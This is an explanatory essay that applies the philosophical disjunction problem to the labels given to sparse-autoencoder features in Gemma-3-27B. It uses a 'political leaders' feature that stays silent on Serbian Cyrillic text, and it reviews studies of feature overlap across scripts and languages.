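# The disjunction problem and what a language model's features represent

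## Features, labels and what it is to represent

The disjunction problem, from the philosophy of mind, concerns states that represent things, such as beliefs and perceptions. The problem is to explain why we should say that a state represents X and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it represents "X or Y" and is never wrong. The same problem now comes up for language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers attach meanings to small pieces of those networks' activity. They call these pieces features and give each one a short label, such as "political leaders". The label amounts to a claim about what the feature represents, and some features behave in ways that make this claim hard to assess.

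### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on that list. The number of tokens per word depends on the language and the script. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) found that Google's model Gemma-3-27B uses about 1.2 tokens per word for English, 1.9 for Russian, 2.0 for Serbian in Latin letters and 2.3 for the same Serbian in Cyrillic.

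Serbian matters here because its speakers write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets (digraphia), and a fixed rule converts one spelling into the other without loss. The tokenizer does not use this rule, and the two scripts share no tokens, as Karne noted in an earlier study of Serbian, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026). The tokens themselves don't indicate that "predsednik" and "председник" are the same word, meaning "president", so if the model treats them alike, it learned to do so in training.

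The model next looks up a vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, a few thousand of them in a model of this size, and one can picture it as a point or an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and after it a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out some rescaling:

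h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the vectors halfway through that layer, after attention and before the MLP. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and the numbers in it activations. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers. After the last one, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. By then that vector can hold information from all the text before it. Karne measures only at the last token of a sentence, because averaging over the tokens or taking the maximum did not cleanly separate matched sentences from the unrelated baseline sentences.

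### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single number in an activation vector (a "neuron") is often hard to interpret because it can respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. One popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap slightly. This idea led researchers to look for directions, but Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis because neurons can also respond to several concepts when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

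Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network they train after the language model is finished. It rewrites one activation vector as a short list of active features drawn from a very long list of possible ones. The SAEs relevant to the Serbian case come from *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025). They work in three steps.

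An encoder first computes a score for every feature from the activation vector x. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus a constant. Then comes a gate. Each feature i has its own threshold θ_i, and its output z_i equals its score a_i if the score exceeds the threshold, and zero otherwise:

z_i = a_i if a_i > θ_i, and z_i = 0 if not

Finally, a decoder approximately rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's direction by that feature's output and adding the results, again with a constant. Training adjusts the weights, directions and thresholds together to keep the rebuilt vector close to the original and the number of active features near a small target. The SAEs that Karne used have 16,384 features per layer, and the target sparsity leaves roughly ten to twenty of them active at a time. A feature is active, or "fires", when its output is above zero.

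As a toy example, suppose activation vectors have only two entries and an SAE has three features, A, B and C, with all constants set to zero. Each feature's score is the sum of the products of matching entries in its direction and the activation vector.

| Feature | Direction | Threshold | Score for (6, 8) | Output | Score for (8, 0) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 7 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
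| B | (0, 1) | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 10 | 10 | 4.8 | 0 |

For the vector (6, 8), feature C scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10 and passes its threshold, while A and B fall below theirs. The decoder computes 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), so one active feature is enough to reconstruct both numbers. For (8, 0), only feature A is active and the reconstruction is again exact, though real SAEs leave some error.

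In the last column, B and C both have an output of zero, although C scored 4.8 against a threshold of 5 and B scored 0 against a threshold of 9. Anyone who sees only the outputs cannot tell a feature that almost fired from one that was far from firing.

Features that fire tend to exceed their thresholds comfortably. At layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, Karne found thresholds ranging from about 201 to 5,198. The median active feature reached 1.67 times its own threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within a tenth of theirs. These figures leave out every feature whose score fell below its threshold, so they give no information about the features that didn't fire.

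### Where the labels come from

The features an SAE learns are directions identified only by number. Each layer has thousands of them, so researchers use another language model to work out what each one responds to.

To label the features, a program runs a large stock of text through the model under study and records where each feature fires and how strongly. It then gives the passages with the strongest firing to the labelling model, which writes a short phrase for what they have in common. Some versions mark the important words first. EleutherAI, a research group, puts delimiters around the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly. The standard method on Neuronpedia, the public website from which Karne took the labels, shows the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token itself, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Labels for other Gemma features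 on the site include "browser developer tools" and "legal representation". The site also published, as the label for another feature, several hundred words in which the labelling model considers what the pattern might be.

For one Gemma-3-27B feature, Neuronpedia lists 392,802 passages of 256 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens, from a version of the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. But the labeller receives only a handful of snippets on which the feature fires most strongly, so its phrase summarises a small, unrepresentative sample. The sample leaves out passages on which the feature fires weakly and passages on the same subject on which it does not fire at all. It also cannot show how the feature responds to kinds of text that the collection hardly contains. A labeller given ten English snippets about presidents and prime ministers would reasonably write "political leaders"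 whether or not the feature also responded to Serbian text about presidents.

The same bias can affect how people check the labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations give unreliable results because they typically use only the highest-activating inputs. Testing a label on new text of all kinds is better, but it still shows only how well the label predicts when the feature fires. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper about causal claims in interpretability, that such a test doesn't show whether the feature plays the causal role in the model that its label suggests.

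### Representing something, and getting it wrong

Most philosophers would say that you can predict well when a feature fires without knowing what it represents, because they use "represent" more strictly than engineers do. In machine learning, almost any pattern of activity can be called a representation. In the stricter usage, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) set out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a representation is a part of a system whose function is to encode information about something outside the system, and so to drive appropriate behaviour.

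Function matters because anything that has a function can fail to perform it. Wet pavement goes with rain so regularly that a person who sees it in the morning can infer that it rained overnight. If a burst pipe wet the street instead, the person's inference is mistaken, but the pavement doesn't misrepresent anything, because indicating rain is not its function. A rain symbol on a weather map does have that function, so the symbol is wrong if it shows rain for Tuesday and Tuesday stays dry.

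Correlation alone can't explain how a state could misrepresent something. If wet pavement accompanies rain nine times out of ten, the tenth case only weakens the correlation. To call a case an error, we need a standard that the state was meant to meet, and that standard has to come from something other than the record of when the state occurred.

So a state can easily carry information about something without representing it. Joshi and colleagues give an example from language models. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, that shows refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, since an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. Williams and colleagues report a related argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who hold that an information-carrying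 state counts as a belief only if the system uses it, so that it causes behaviour appropriate to what it is about. Belief is a more demanding notion than representation, but the same distinction between having information and using it applies to both.

A second distinction is between a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational item that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. On the weather map, the vehicle is a patch of ink or pixels in the shape of a cloud with drops under it, and the content is rain. Someone could know everything about the symbol's shape and colour and still not know what would make it correct.

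Williams and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Even when it refers to the vehicle, it can mean a neuron, a direction, a larger subspace of the activations, one output of an SAE, or a node in a circuit, which is a map of the parts of a model that jointly produce some behaviour. McDougall and colleagues call the directions that their SAEs learn "latents", to distinguish them from the conceptual features that, by hypothesis, make up the model's own vectors. Most other researchers still call them "features". In what follows, a feature is a vehicle, normally one output of an SAE together with the direction in the model that it tracks. What the feature represents, if anything, is its content.

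A label, then, is a proposal about content that rests on evidence about when the vehicle is active.

### Feature 3041

In the study of labels, Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B in four forms: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. The sentences come from FLORES+, a benchmark of professional translations, and a program converted the Cyrillic Serbian to Latin script letter by letter. One sentence begins "Hu encouraged developing countries to avoid the old path" (presumably Hu Jintao, then president of China).

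Feature 3041 at layer 53, late in the network, fired on this sentence in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Claude Sonnet had labelled the feature "political leaders", and Gemini Flash Lite had independently labelled it "political leaders or figures".

This is only one feature and one sentence, which Karne printed to illustrate a pattern across many, but it is an unusually clean case. The sentence's subject cannot explain why the feature didn't fire on the Serbian Cyrillic version, since all four versions have the same subject. The feature can respond to Serbian, because it fired on the Latin version, which has the same words in the same order. It can also respond to Cyrillic text, because it fired on the Russian version. The Serbian Cyrillic version differs from the others in its combination of language and script, along with whatever that combination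 does to the tokens and to everything the model computes from them.

There are two ways to describe what happened. Perhaps the feature has general content: it represents text about political leaders, in whatever language or script. Then its silence on the Cyrillic sentence was a miss, a failure to fire when the thing it represents was there. Or perhaps it has restricted content, something like "text about political leaders in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian". In that case nothing of the kind was present, the feature was right to stay silent, and the mistake lies in the label. (A sceptic will add that the feature may only correlate with its subject, like the pavement with rain, and then there was no mistake for it to make.)

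The evidence behind the label gives no grounds for rejecting the restricted description, even though it sounds contrived, since the labellers worked from passages on which the feature fired. The choice of description also matters in practice. Karne imagines an auditor who relies on a feature labelled "deception" and needs to know what to conclude when it doesn't fire on a text. By collecting more firing records of the same kind, the auditor would learn how often this happens, but each new case in Serbian Cyrillic would count as a miss under the unrestricted description and as a correct response under the restricted one.

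## The disjunction problem, for false alarms and for silence

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) gave the disjunction problem its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. Fodor wanted to know how a physical state, such as a pattern of activity in a brain, can be about something outside itself. The answer could not use words like "means" or "true", because an explanation of meaning that relies on meaning is circular. Fodor knew of only two kinds of theory that might qualify. On resemblance theories, a state represents whatever it resembles. These fail because a sitter resembles her portrait just as much as the portrait resembles her, but she doesn't represent the portrait. On causal theories, a state represents whatever causes it. Fodor thought that something like them was the best hope available, but they have great trouble accounting for mistakes.

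### How a mistake disappears

In the book *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor called the simplest version the crude causal theory. On this theory a symbol expresses a property if all instances of the property, and only those, cause the symbol to occur. Suppose a person's brain contains a symbol, HORSE, that normally occurs when the person sees a horse. One night it occurs when the animal in the field is a cow. We would like to say that the person mistook the cow for a horse, but a causal theorist seems unable to say so:

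1. A symbol represents whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses reliably cause HORSE.
3. Cows at night reliably cause HORSE too.
4. So HORSE represents "horse or cow at night".
5. The animal in the field is a cow at night, and so it is a horse or a cow at night.
6. So HORSE was correct, and nobody made a mistake.

The same steps go through for any other mistake, so the theory leaves no room for error at all.

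One objection to the third step is that cows at night fool people only now and then. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, replies that we can always make the connection reliable by describing the case in more detail, specifying the cow, its distance and the light. Some mistakes are reliable without that extra detail. For example, a person who can't tell shrews from mice will take every shrew for a mouse.

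Saying that HORSE represents only the thing it goes with most regularly doesn't solve the problem either, because HORSE correlates better with the disjunction than with horses. In the 1984 paper, Fodor points out that causal theorists already assume something like this, namely that a symbol represents what it "correlates with best". But every time HORSE occurs in front of a cow, its correlation with horses gets worse, while its correlation with horses-or-cows-at-night holds up.

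A symbol's meaning depends on what would have caused it as well as on what did. Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers whose theories Fodor was criticising, accepted this. Suppose a planet has two liquids that nobody can tell apart, H2O and XYZ, and someone there learned the word "water" entirely from XYZ. Dretske held that this person's beliefs about water are about H2O or XYZ, because H2O would have prompted the same beliefs. Finding out what would have set off a given state is hard in a brain but easy in a language model, because a researcher can run any text through the model and look. A longer record of what sets off the state doesn't weaken the argument, though, because it only lets the researcher state the disjunction more exactly.

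The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes four kinds of unwanted cause, using a symbol for dogs as its example. The first is look-alikes, such as foxes in poor light, and cows at night are also of this kind. The second includes a dose of LSD, a brain tumour or an electrode. The third includes questions such as "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which make people think of dogs when no dog is present. The fourth is present even when a real dog causes the symbol, because the dog does so through a pattern of light on the retina. That pattern is also a cause, so why should the symbol represent the dog and not the pattern?

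All four have plausible counterparts for a feature labelled "political leaders". The feature might fire on an article about a bishop or a film star. A researcher can activate it artificially by adding its direction to the model's activations, much as an electrode stimulates a brain. The feature could also fire on a sentence that breaks off at "the most powerful person in the country is", which names no leader, because a name is likely to come next. And text affects the feature only through tokens and the activity of earlier layers, which correspond to the retina.

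Philosophers have tried to exclude the unwanted causes by appealing to information, to the way some causes depend on others, or to function. No proposal is generally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and critics repeatedly object that each one tacitly assumes the notion of meaning it is supposed to explain.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024), the claim that models come to resemble one another as they grow because they are all approximating a single underlying reality. The evidence comes from comparing how two models arrange the same inputs. Researchers compute the similarity K(x_i, x_j) of every pair of inputs in each model, and the models are "aligned" if these similarities agree. Landau and Keren object that this agreement is still only correlation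 and can't determine what the models represent. Suppose that two image models both place a photograph of a cow at night among the horses. Their similarities agree, but the models might share a mistake about horses, or might both have the category "horse or cow at night" and be applying it correctly.

Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed mathematically that as models grow, so does the number of possible accidental correlations between their activations and whatever property a researcher is studying. Once Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported alignment effects disappeared. The same worry applies to features. With 16,384 at each of 62 layers, Gemma-3-27B has about a million, and at least one probably tracks a given subject by luck.

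### When the symbol stays silent

All of these are extra causes, and they make the rival content broader than the one we first had in mind. "Horse or cow at night" includes all horses, and cows at night as well. Feature 3041 has the opposite problem. It did not fire when its subject appeared in Serbian Cyrillic, so the rival content is narrower than the concept.

The crude causal theory has trouble with both false alarms and silence, because it requires that *all* horses and *only* horses cause the symbol. Fodor called the difficulty with "only" the disjunction problem. He treated the difficulty with "all" separately and, as Cummins reports, thought it was the greater of the two. The "all" requirement seems absurd, because horses in Peking have never caused the symbol in a person who has never been there, and the horses of ancient Athens can't cause it in anyone alive today.

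Cummins notes that Fodor never explains why a causal theorist would want this requirement, and supplies the reason. If some cats do not cause a person's cat symbol, it seems that the symbol should represent only the cats that do. It might mean "black-and-white cat", or just one particular cat, Graycat. A causal theorist who wants the symbol to mean "cat" has to insist that every cat would cause it, given a fair chance. The Serbian case is the same, with "text about political leaders" in place of "cat".

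Fodor has a decent account of what counts as a fair chance for simple sensory concepts. Scientists who study perception can say, without mentioning meaning, how much of a wall has to be red, how bright the light must be and how close a person must stand to see red. But a person can stand in front of a horse in excellent light and think about something else. So for horses, Fodor requires only that some mechanism in the person, however it works, leads reliably from horses, by way of how they look, to the concept HORSE.

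Cummins finds this too easy. For any occasion on which a cat did cause the cat symbol, we can call whatever made that happen M, and then say that a cat would cause the symbol if M operated on it in similar circumstances. This avoids words like "means", but it doesn't explain anything. It is like defining caloric, the heat-fluid of eighteenth-century physics, as the stuff that increases in a pan of water when you put the pan on a lighted stove.

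The recipe breaks down for feature 3041 because it depends on what counts as "like" circumstances. Some mechanism made the feature fire on the English sentence about Hu, and we can ask whether the Cyrillic sentence met that mechanism in like circumstances. If script is one of the circumstances, Cyrillic resembles bad light. The sentence never had a fair chance to make the feature fire, and the feature can still represent political leaders in general. If script is part of what the feature responds to, the sentence did have a fair chance, and the feature's silence is a reason to narrow its content. The recipe gives no answer until we decide whether Cyrillic is like a dark night or like a different animal, which is the question we started with.

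Asking which conditions are normal may not settle this, because conditions that are normal for a reader may not be normal for the model. As Karne notes, Serbian speakers use the two scripts about equally often in everyday life, so Cyrillic is not an unusual condition for a reader of Serbian. But it could still be rare in the text Google trained the model on.

### What each content counts as an error

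For feature 3041, the general content covers political leaders in every written form, and the restricted content covers only the three forms in which the feature fired on the sentence about Hu. A miss is an error only if the content covers the text that the feature missed. If the feature fires when the labelled subject is absent, that false alarm is an error under either content.

| Text | What the feature does | If the content is general | If the content is restricted |
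|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, in English | fires | correct | correct |
| Leaders, in Latin-script Serbian | stays silent | error | error |
| Leaders, in Serbian Cyrillic | stays silent | error | correct |
| Leaders, in Serbian Cyrillic | fires | correct | error |
| Weather, in English | fires | error | error |
| Weather, in Serbian Cyrillic | stays silent | correct | correct |

The two contents disagree here only about Serbian Cyrillic text on political leaders, but they disagree both about whether silence on it is a mistake and about whether firing on it is. This is awkward for anyone who prefers the restricted content. If the feature did fire on another Serbian Cyrillic sentence about a president, that would count as a mistake, even though the sentence is about exactly the subject on the feature's label. Hardly anyone would call that a mistake. One could adjust the content again to include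 that sentence, but then it starts to look like a copy of the record of what the feature fired on.

An invented example shows where such adjustments lead. In a collection of 1,000 texts, 100 are about political leaders, 25 in each of the four forms. The feature fires on 70 of the 75 in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, on 2 of the 25 in Serbian Cyrillic, and on 6 of the 900 texts about other things. Of those 6, 5 are the only texts in the collection about film stars.

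| Proposed content | Silent when present | Fires when absent | Total mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, in any form | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Leaders, except in Serbian Cyrillic | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Leaders, except in Serbian Cyrillic, or film stars | 5 | 3 | 8 |

If a feature's content is whatever it correlates with best, the restricted content fits better than the general one, and the mixture that includes film stars fits better than both. Excluding the silent cases and including the false alarms both change the content to match the record of when the feature fired. Repeating these changes eventually removes every mismatch. Defining the content as "whatever lifts the feature's score above its threshold" removes them all at once, because that is the condition for firing, and so the feature can never be wrong.

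The restricted content is a disjunction in a fairly plain sense. If L stands for "about political leaders" and E, R and S stand for the three forms, the content is L and (E or R or S), which is the same as (L and E) or (L and R) or (L and S). Both this content and "horse or cow at night" are suspicious because someone assembled them to fit the record, and nobody would have thought of them otherwise. The word "or" can't be the problem, because "about political leaders and not in Serbian Cyrillic" says much the same thing without it, and the general content could be written with "or" too, by listing every language and script.

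The Serbian case is more like the example of the dog and its patterns on the retina than the example of the cow at night. A dog produces different patterns when seen from the front, from behind and from the far side of a hedge. If a symbol responds to most of these views but not to the view from directly below, it is unclear whether it represents dogs or only the particular views that activate it. In the Serbian case, political leaders as a subject correspond to the dog, and the written forms correspond to the views.

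The comparison is imperfect, though. A pattern on the retina is inside the observer, which gives some reason to think that a symbol guiding behaviour is about the dog rather than the pattern. But script, like the subject of the text, is outside the model. "Text in Latin letters" is as legitimate a thing to represent as "text about presidents", and a model that must continue in the same alphabet needs to track both. So one can't dismiss the restricted content merely by saying that minds represent objects and not their appearances.

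### Errors as bad predictions

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that interpretability researchers can run into this problem without recognising it. It is a LessWrong dialogue between John, who speaks for AI alignment research, and Steve, who speaks for philosophy. John imagines an image generator with a vector for horses. When someone gives it a noisy picture of a cow at night, the horse vector becomes active and the program cleans up the picture into a horse. A researcher who searches for a vector that is active when, and only when, horses are present won't find one. The researcher may well find the true horse vector but conclude that it has several unrelated meanings, when it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong. John allows that the vector may also fail to become active when it should.

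Steve's remedy is to appeal to function, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. But Steve is unsure how this applies to language models. If a model writes that the earth is flat, readers can call that false by their own standards, but by the model's standards, if it has any, it may simply have predicted the next words well.

One forum reply proposes that a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is mistaken if, and only if, it leads the observer to predict badly. Shining a flashlight on the animal tests the prediction. If the observer thought brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, the response may have meant "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expected a horse and the light shows a cow, the observer was objectively wrong. The commenter prefers this test to one based on function because people can also be wrong about things that never mattered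 to their ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

Academic papers make similar suggestions. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a state that responds both to faces and to electrical outlets. The state is a perfectly good representation of "face or outlet" if we consider only the information it carries, but its response to an outlet is an error if we consider it in relation to a task such as identifying other people. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network whose internal workings nearly match those of a simple circuit that checks whether two shapes are the same. Where the match fails, it is natural to say that part of the network misrepresents two different shapes as the same, and this may help explain the network's wrong answer.

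The flashlight test is appealing for language models because their predictions are probabilities for the next token, which anyone can check against the token that came next. With people, the test risks being circular, since we would have to know what the observer's prediction was about before we could call it wrong.

It helps less with silence, though. We can look for the expectations the horse neuron produces when it fires, but feature 3041 produces none when it fails to fire, so we can only look at what the rest of the network predicts. If the model continues the Cyrillic sentence as well as the Latin one, the feature may never have been responsible for Cyrillic, or it may have failed and something else made up for it. If the model does worse on the Cyrillic sentence, the cause may have nothing to do with this feature.

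Probabilistic predictions also make errors harder to identify. Suppose a model gives "horse" 95% in circumstances where the animal turns out to be a cow one time in twenty. If nothing else in the scene separates the two, its forecasts are as good as they could be, so it is hard to say the model is wrong when the animal is a cow. The better a model's probabilities match the facts, the less often the flashlight test will find a mistake, even if we would still want to say that its horse feature fired at a cow.

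Other commenters on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* question different parts of the set-up. One suggests that firing at cows counts as a malfunction if future selection will remove it, for instance because a friend points out the horns and the person learns. Whether feature 3041 is malfunctioning would then depend on whether Google trains the model further, and it seems odd for the feature's present content to depend on that. Another warns that a feature from a sparse autoencoder may respond to raccoons when the model's own cat detector doesn't, in which case the error is in the autoencoder. A third sees no need for a single correct meaning, as long as researchers can account for everything the model does.

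This last reply, that we should use the better-fitting restricted description and stop talking about errors, may be right for predicting when a feature fires. But Karne's auditor wants to know what to make of a silent "deception" feature, and that depends on whether the silence is an error. If it is, the rest of the model may go on to process the text as if it were honest. If the feature never covered that kind of text, its silence is no evidence either way.

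### Choosing the simpler content

A quicker answer, and probably the one most people think of first, is to choose the simpler description. "Horse" is simpler than "horse or cow at night", and "political leaders" is simpler than "political leaders in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian".

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains the standard warning against this. It defines a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" to us because we define it using "green" and "blue". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which is defined the same way with the colours swapped, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before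 the date, and bleen if not", and would think our word was the contrived one.

The trick works on features too. Say that a text is "leaderish" if it is about political leaders and is not in Serbian Cyrillic, and "liderish" if it is about political leaders and is in Serbian Cyrillic. In a language with only these two words, the general content is "leaderish or liderish", while the content with the exception is just "leaderish". Nobody speaks this way, but the network doesn't receive its input in English concepts either. It receives tokens, and a list of token sequences needs more entries for the general content than for the restricted one.

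Preferring simpler interpretations of a feature also leads to interpretations that are too broad, unless another constraint limits them. "Text about politics" is simpler than "text about political leaders", and "text" is simpler than either.

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis offered a way to prefer "green" without relying on anyone's vocabulary. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them are really alike. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as charge and mass. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the fundamental ones. On his view, when two interpretations fit a thinker's behaviour about equally well, the correct one assigns the more natural contents. Horses have a common ancestry and anatomy that they don't share with cows standing in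 the dark, so this rule favours "horse" over "horse or cow in the dark".

This helps somewhat in the Serbian case. The obvious way to define the restricted content is to define the general content and then add an exception, which always makes the restricted content less natural. But "political leader" is itself very far from physics, and nobody has a practical way to measure the distance. An interpreter also has to weigh naturalness against fit, and Lewis gave no rule for doing so. In the invented example, the general content has 21 more mismatches than the restricted one, and without such a rule we can't tell whether its greater naturalness makes up for them.

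Some philosophers doubt that any permissible rule will narrow the candidates to one. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, an online discussion, Daniel Weiskopf blames a problem that W. V. Quine illustrated with an imaginary word, "gavagai", which people say whenever a rabbit runs past. It could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and we can't tell which from when people say it, because one is never there without the other. Weiskopf thinks this problem is everywhere and probably can't be solved within the rules that Fodor and others set themselves. The Serbian case is a little easier, because general and restricted content apply to different sets of actual texts.

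According to Lewis, nobody decides what is natural for a network. Which things are alike is a fact about the world, and it is the same for every thinker. One could instead call a grouping natural for a particular network if the network handles its members in much the same way, which researchers can measure. If most of a model's active features stay the same when Serbian text changes script, a boundary around Serbian Cyrillic is odd for the network as well as for us. But the boundary may be natural for the network if most of those features change, even if it sounds contrived in English.

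## What happens to features when Serbian changes script

Most of a model's active features stay the same when Serbian text switches between Cyrillic and Latin script. Karne showed this in two studies by running matched sentences through Google's Gemma models in both scripts and comparing which features fired. For the network as a whole, it would therefore be odd to treat Serbian Cyrillic as a separate category. But features with labels like "political leaders" fail to fire more often on Cyrillic text than on the same text in Latin script, at least in the later layers.

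Serbian suits this kind of test unusually well because the words stay the same when the script changes. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) lists Malay and Punjabi as other languages with two scripts, and distinguishes them from Japanese, which mixes several scripts within one text. Researchers have also compared Hindi with Urdu, a close relative written in a different script. But the two languages' vocabularies differ and no clean rule converts one spelling into the other, so a change in the features might come from a change in the words.

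### Counting shared features

To compare two texts, Karne lists the features that fire on each and computes the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the Latin version of a sentence activates features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the Cyrillic version activates 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. They share four of the six features, so J is about 0.67, even though each version shares 80% of its features with the other. When both versions activate the same number of features, the shared fraction of each is 2J / (1 + J), which is often easier to think about than J.

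The earlier study used 30 short sentences on everyday and abstract subjects. Each was paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and recorded the features at three or four layers of each.

Averaged over models and layers, the same sentence in the two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, which means that each version shared roughly 73% of its features with the other. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had an overlap of 0.28.

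Some publishers put out the same article in both alphabets, so the models could have memorised pairs of texts. Karne therefore also compared a sentence in one script with its paraphrase in the other, a pairing that training text rarely contains. The overlap was still 0.47.

The averages hide a large effect of model size:

| Model | Same sentence, two scripts | Paraphrase, same Serbian script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
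|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Karne's most striking claim is that changing the script disturbs the features less than changing the wording. The table supports this for models with 4 billion parameters or more. At 1 billion, the two changes disturb the features about equally, and in the smallest model the change of script disturbs them more. In that model, the features of two sentences in different scripts also overlap only slightly more when the sentences have the same meaning than when they are unrelated. Larger models seem to be better at treating the two alphabets alike.

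### Script, wording, language and meaning

The study of labels repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Its 300 sentences came in about equal numbers from Wikinews, Wikibooks and Wikivoyage. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each English sentence and translated it into Russian and Serbian, and native speakers then checked the results. They corrected 12 of the 300 English paraphrases, 28 of the Russian and 88 of the Serbian. Each sentence also had an unrelated partner of similar length. With this material Karne could change one aspect of a text and keep the others, or change all of them except the meaning. These are the mean overlaps for Gemma-3-27B:

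| What changes | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language together | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning too | 0.13 |

By the formula above, an overlap of 0.73 means that about 84% of the features stay active when the script changes. At layer 31, where the average text activates 22 features, about 19 would stay active. Two texts that share only their meaning still have over half of their features in common, and the overlap reaches 0.57 in the middle of the network.

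These overlaps fell in the same order with autoencoders that had 16 times as many features, and in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with a different tokenizer. But Llama's overlaps were lower throughout, at 0.48 for a change of script, and they dipped in the late layers.

We can't tell from these averages how any particular feature behaves. If 84% of features carry over, the remaining 16% might be the same features every time or different ones for each sentence.

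### Features that follow the script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used a program to rewrite text in Hindi, Russian, Chinese and several other languages in Latin letters, then identified the features associated with each language in its usual script and in romanized form. The two sets overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Romanized text did not share its features with English either. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi changed most of the set.

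The results differ mainly because the two studies looked at different features. Verma and colleagues measured how often each feature fires in each language, scaled these rates so that they add up to one, and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the scaled rate for language k. The entropy is zero if a feature fires in only one language, and highest if it fires equally often in all of them. They kept features that had low entropy and fired in at least 98% of some language's sentences and on at least a tenth of that language's tokens.

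A feature for political leaders could never pass this test, because most sentences in any language are about something else. The features that pass respond to nearly all text in Hindi, for example, or in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Karne did roughly the reverse, choosing features that fire in both English and Russian and then discarding those whose labels mention a script or a language. So both studies can be right, and they probably examined almost none of the same features.

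Script-specific features may also be a small minority. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* sorted the 16,384 features that an autoencoder found at one layer of a model built for more than 70 languages. About 76% were universal, 6% were script-specific and 1.4% were language-specific. Most of the rest were mixed.

Another difference is that Latin script is an ordinary way to write Serbian, while few people write Chinese in the Latin letters that a conversion program produces. Verma and colleagues reply that the larger models understand romanized text, which they tested by having the models translate it into English. The reply is convincing for Russian, where Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 from the normal spelling and 0.67 from the romanized one, on a scale that compares each translation with a reference. But its score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 on Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 on Japanese, so unfamiliarity could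 still explain much of the separation in those languages.

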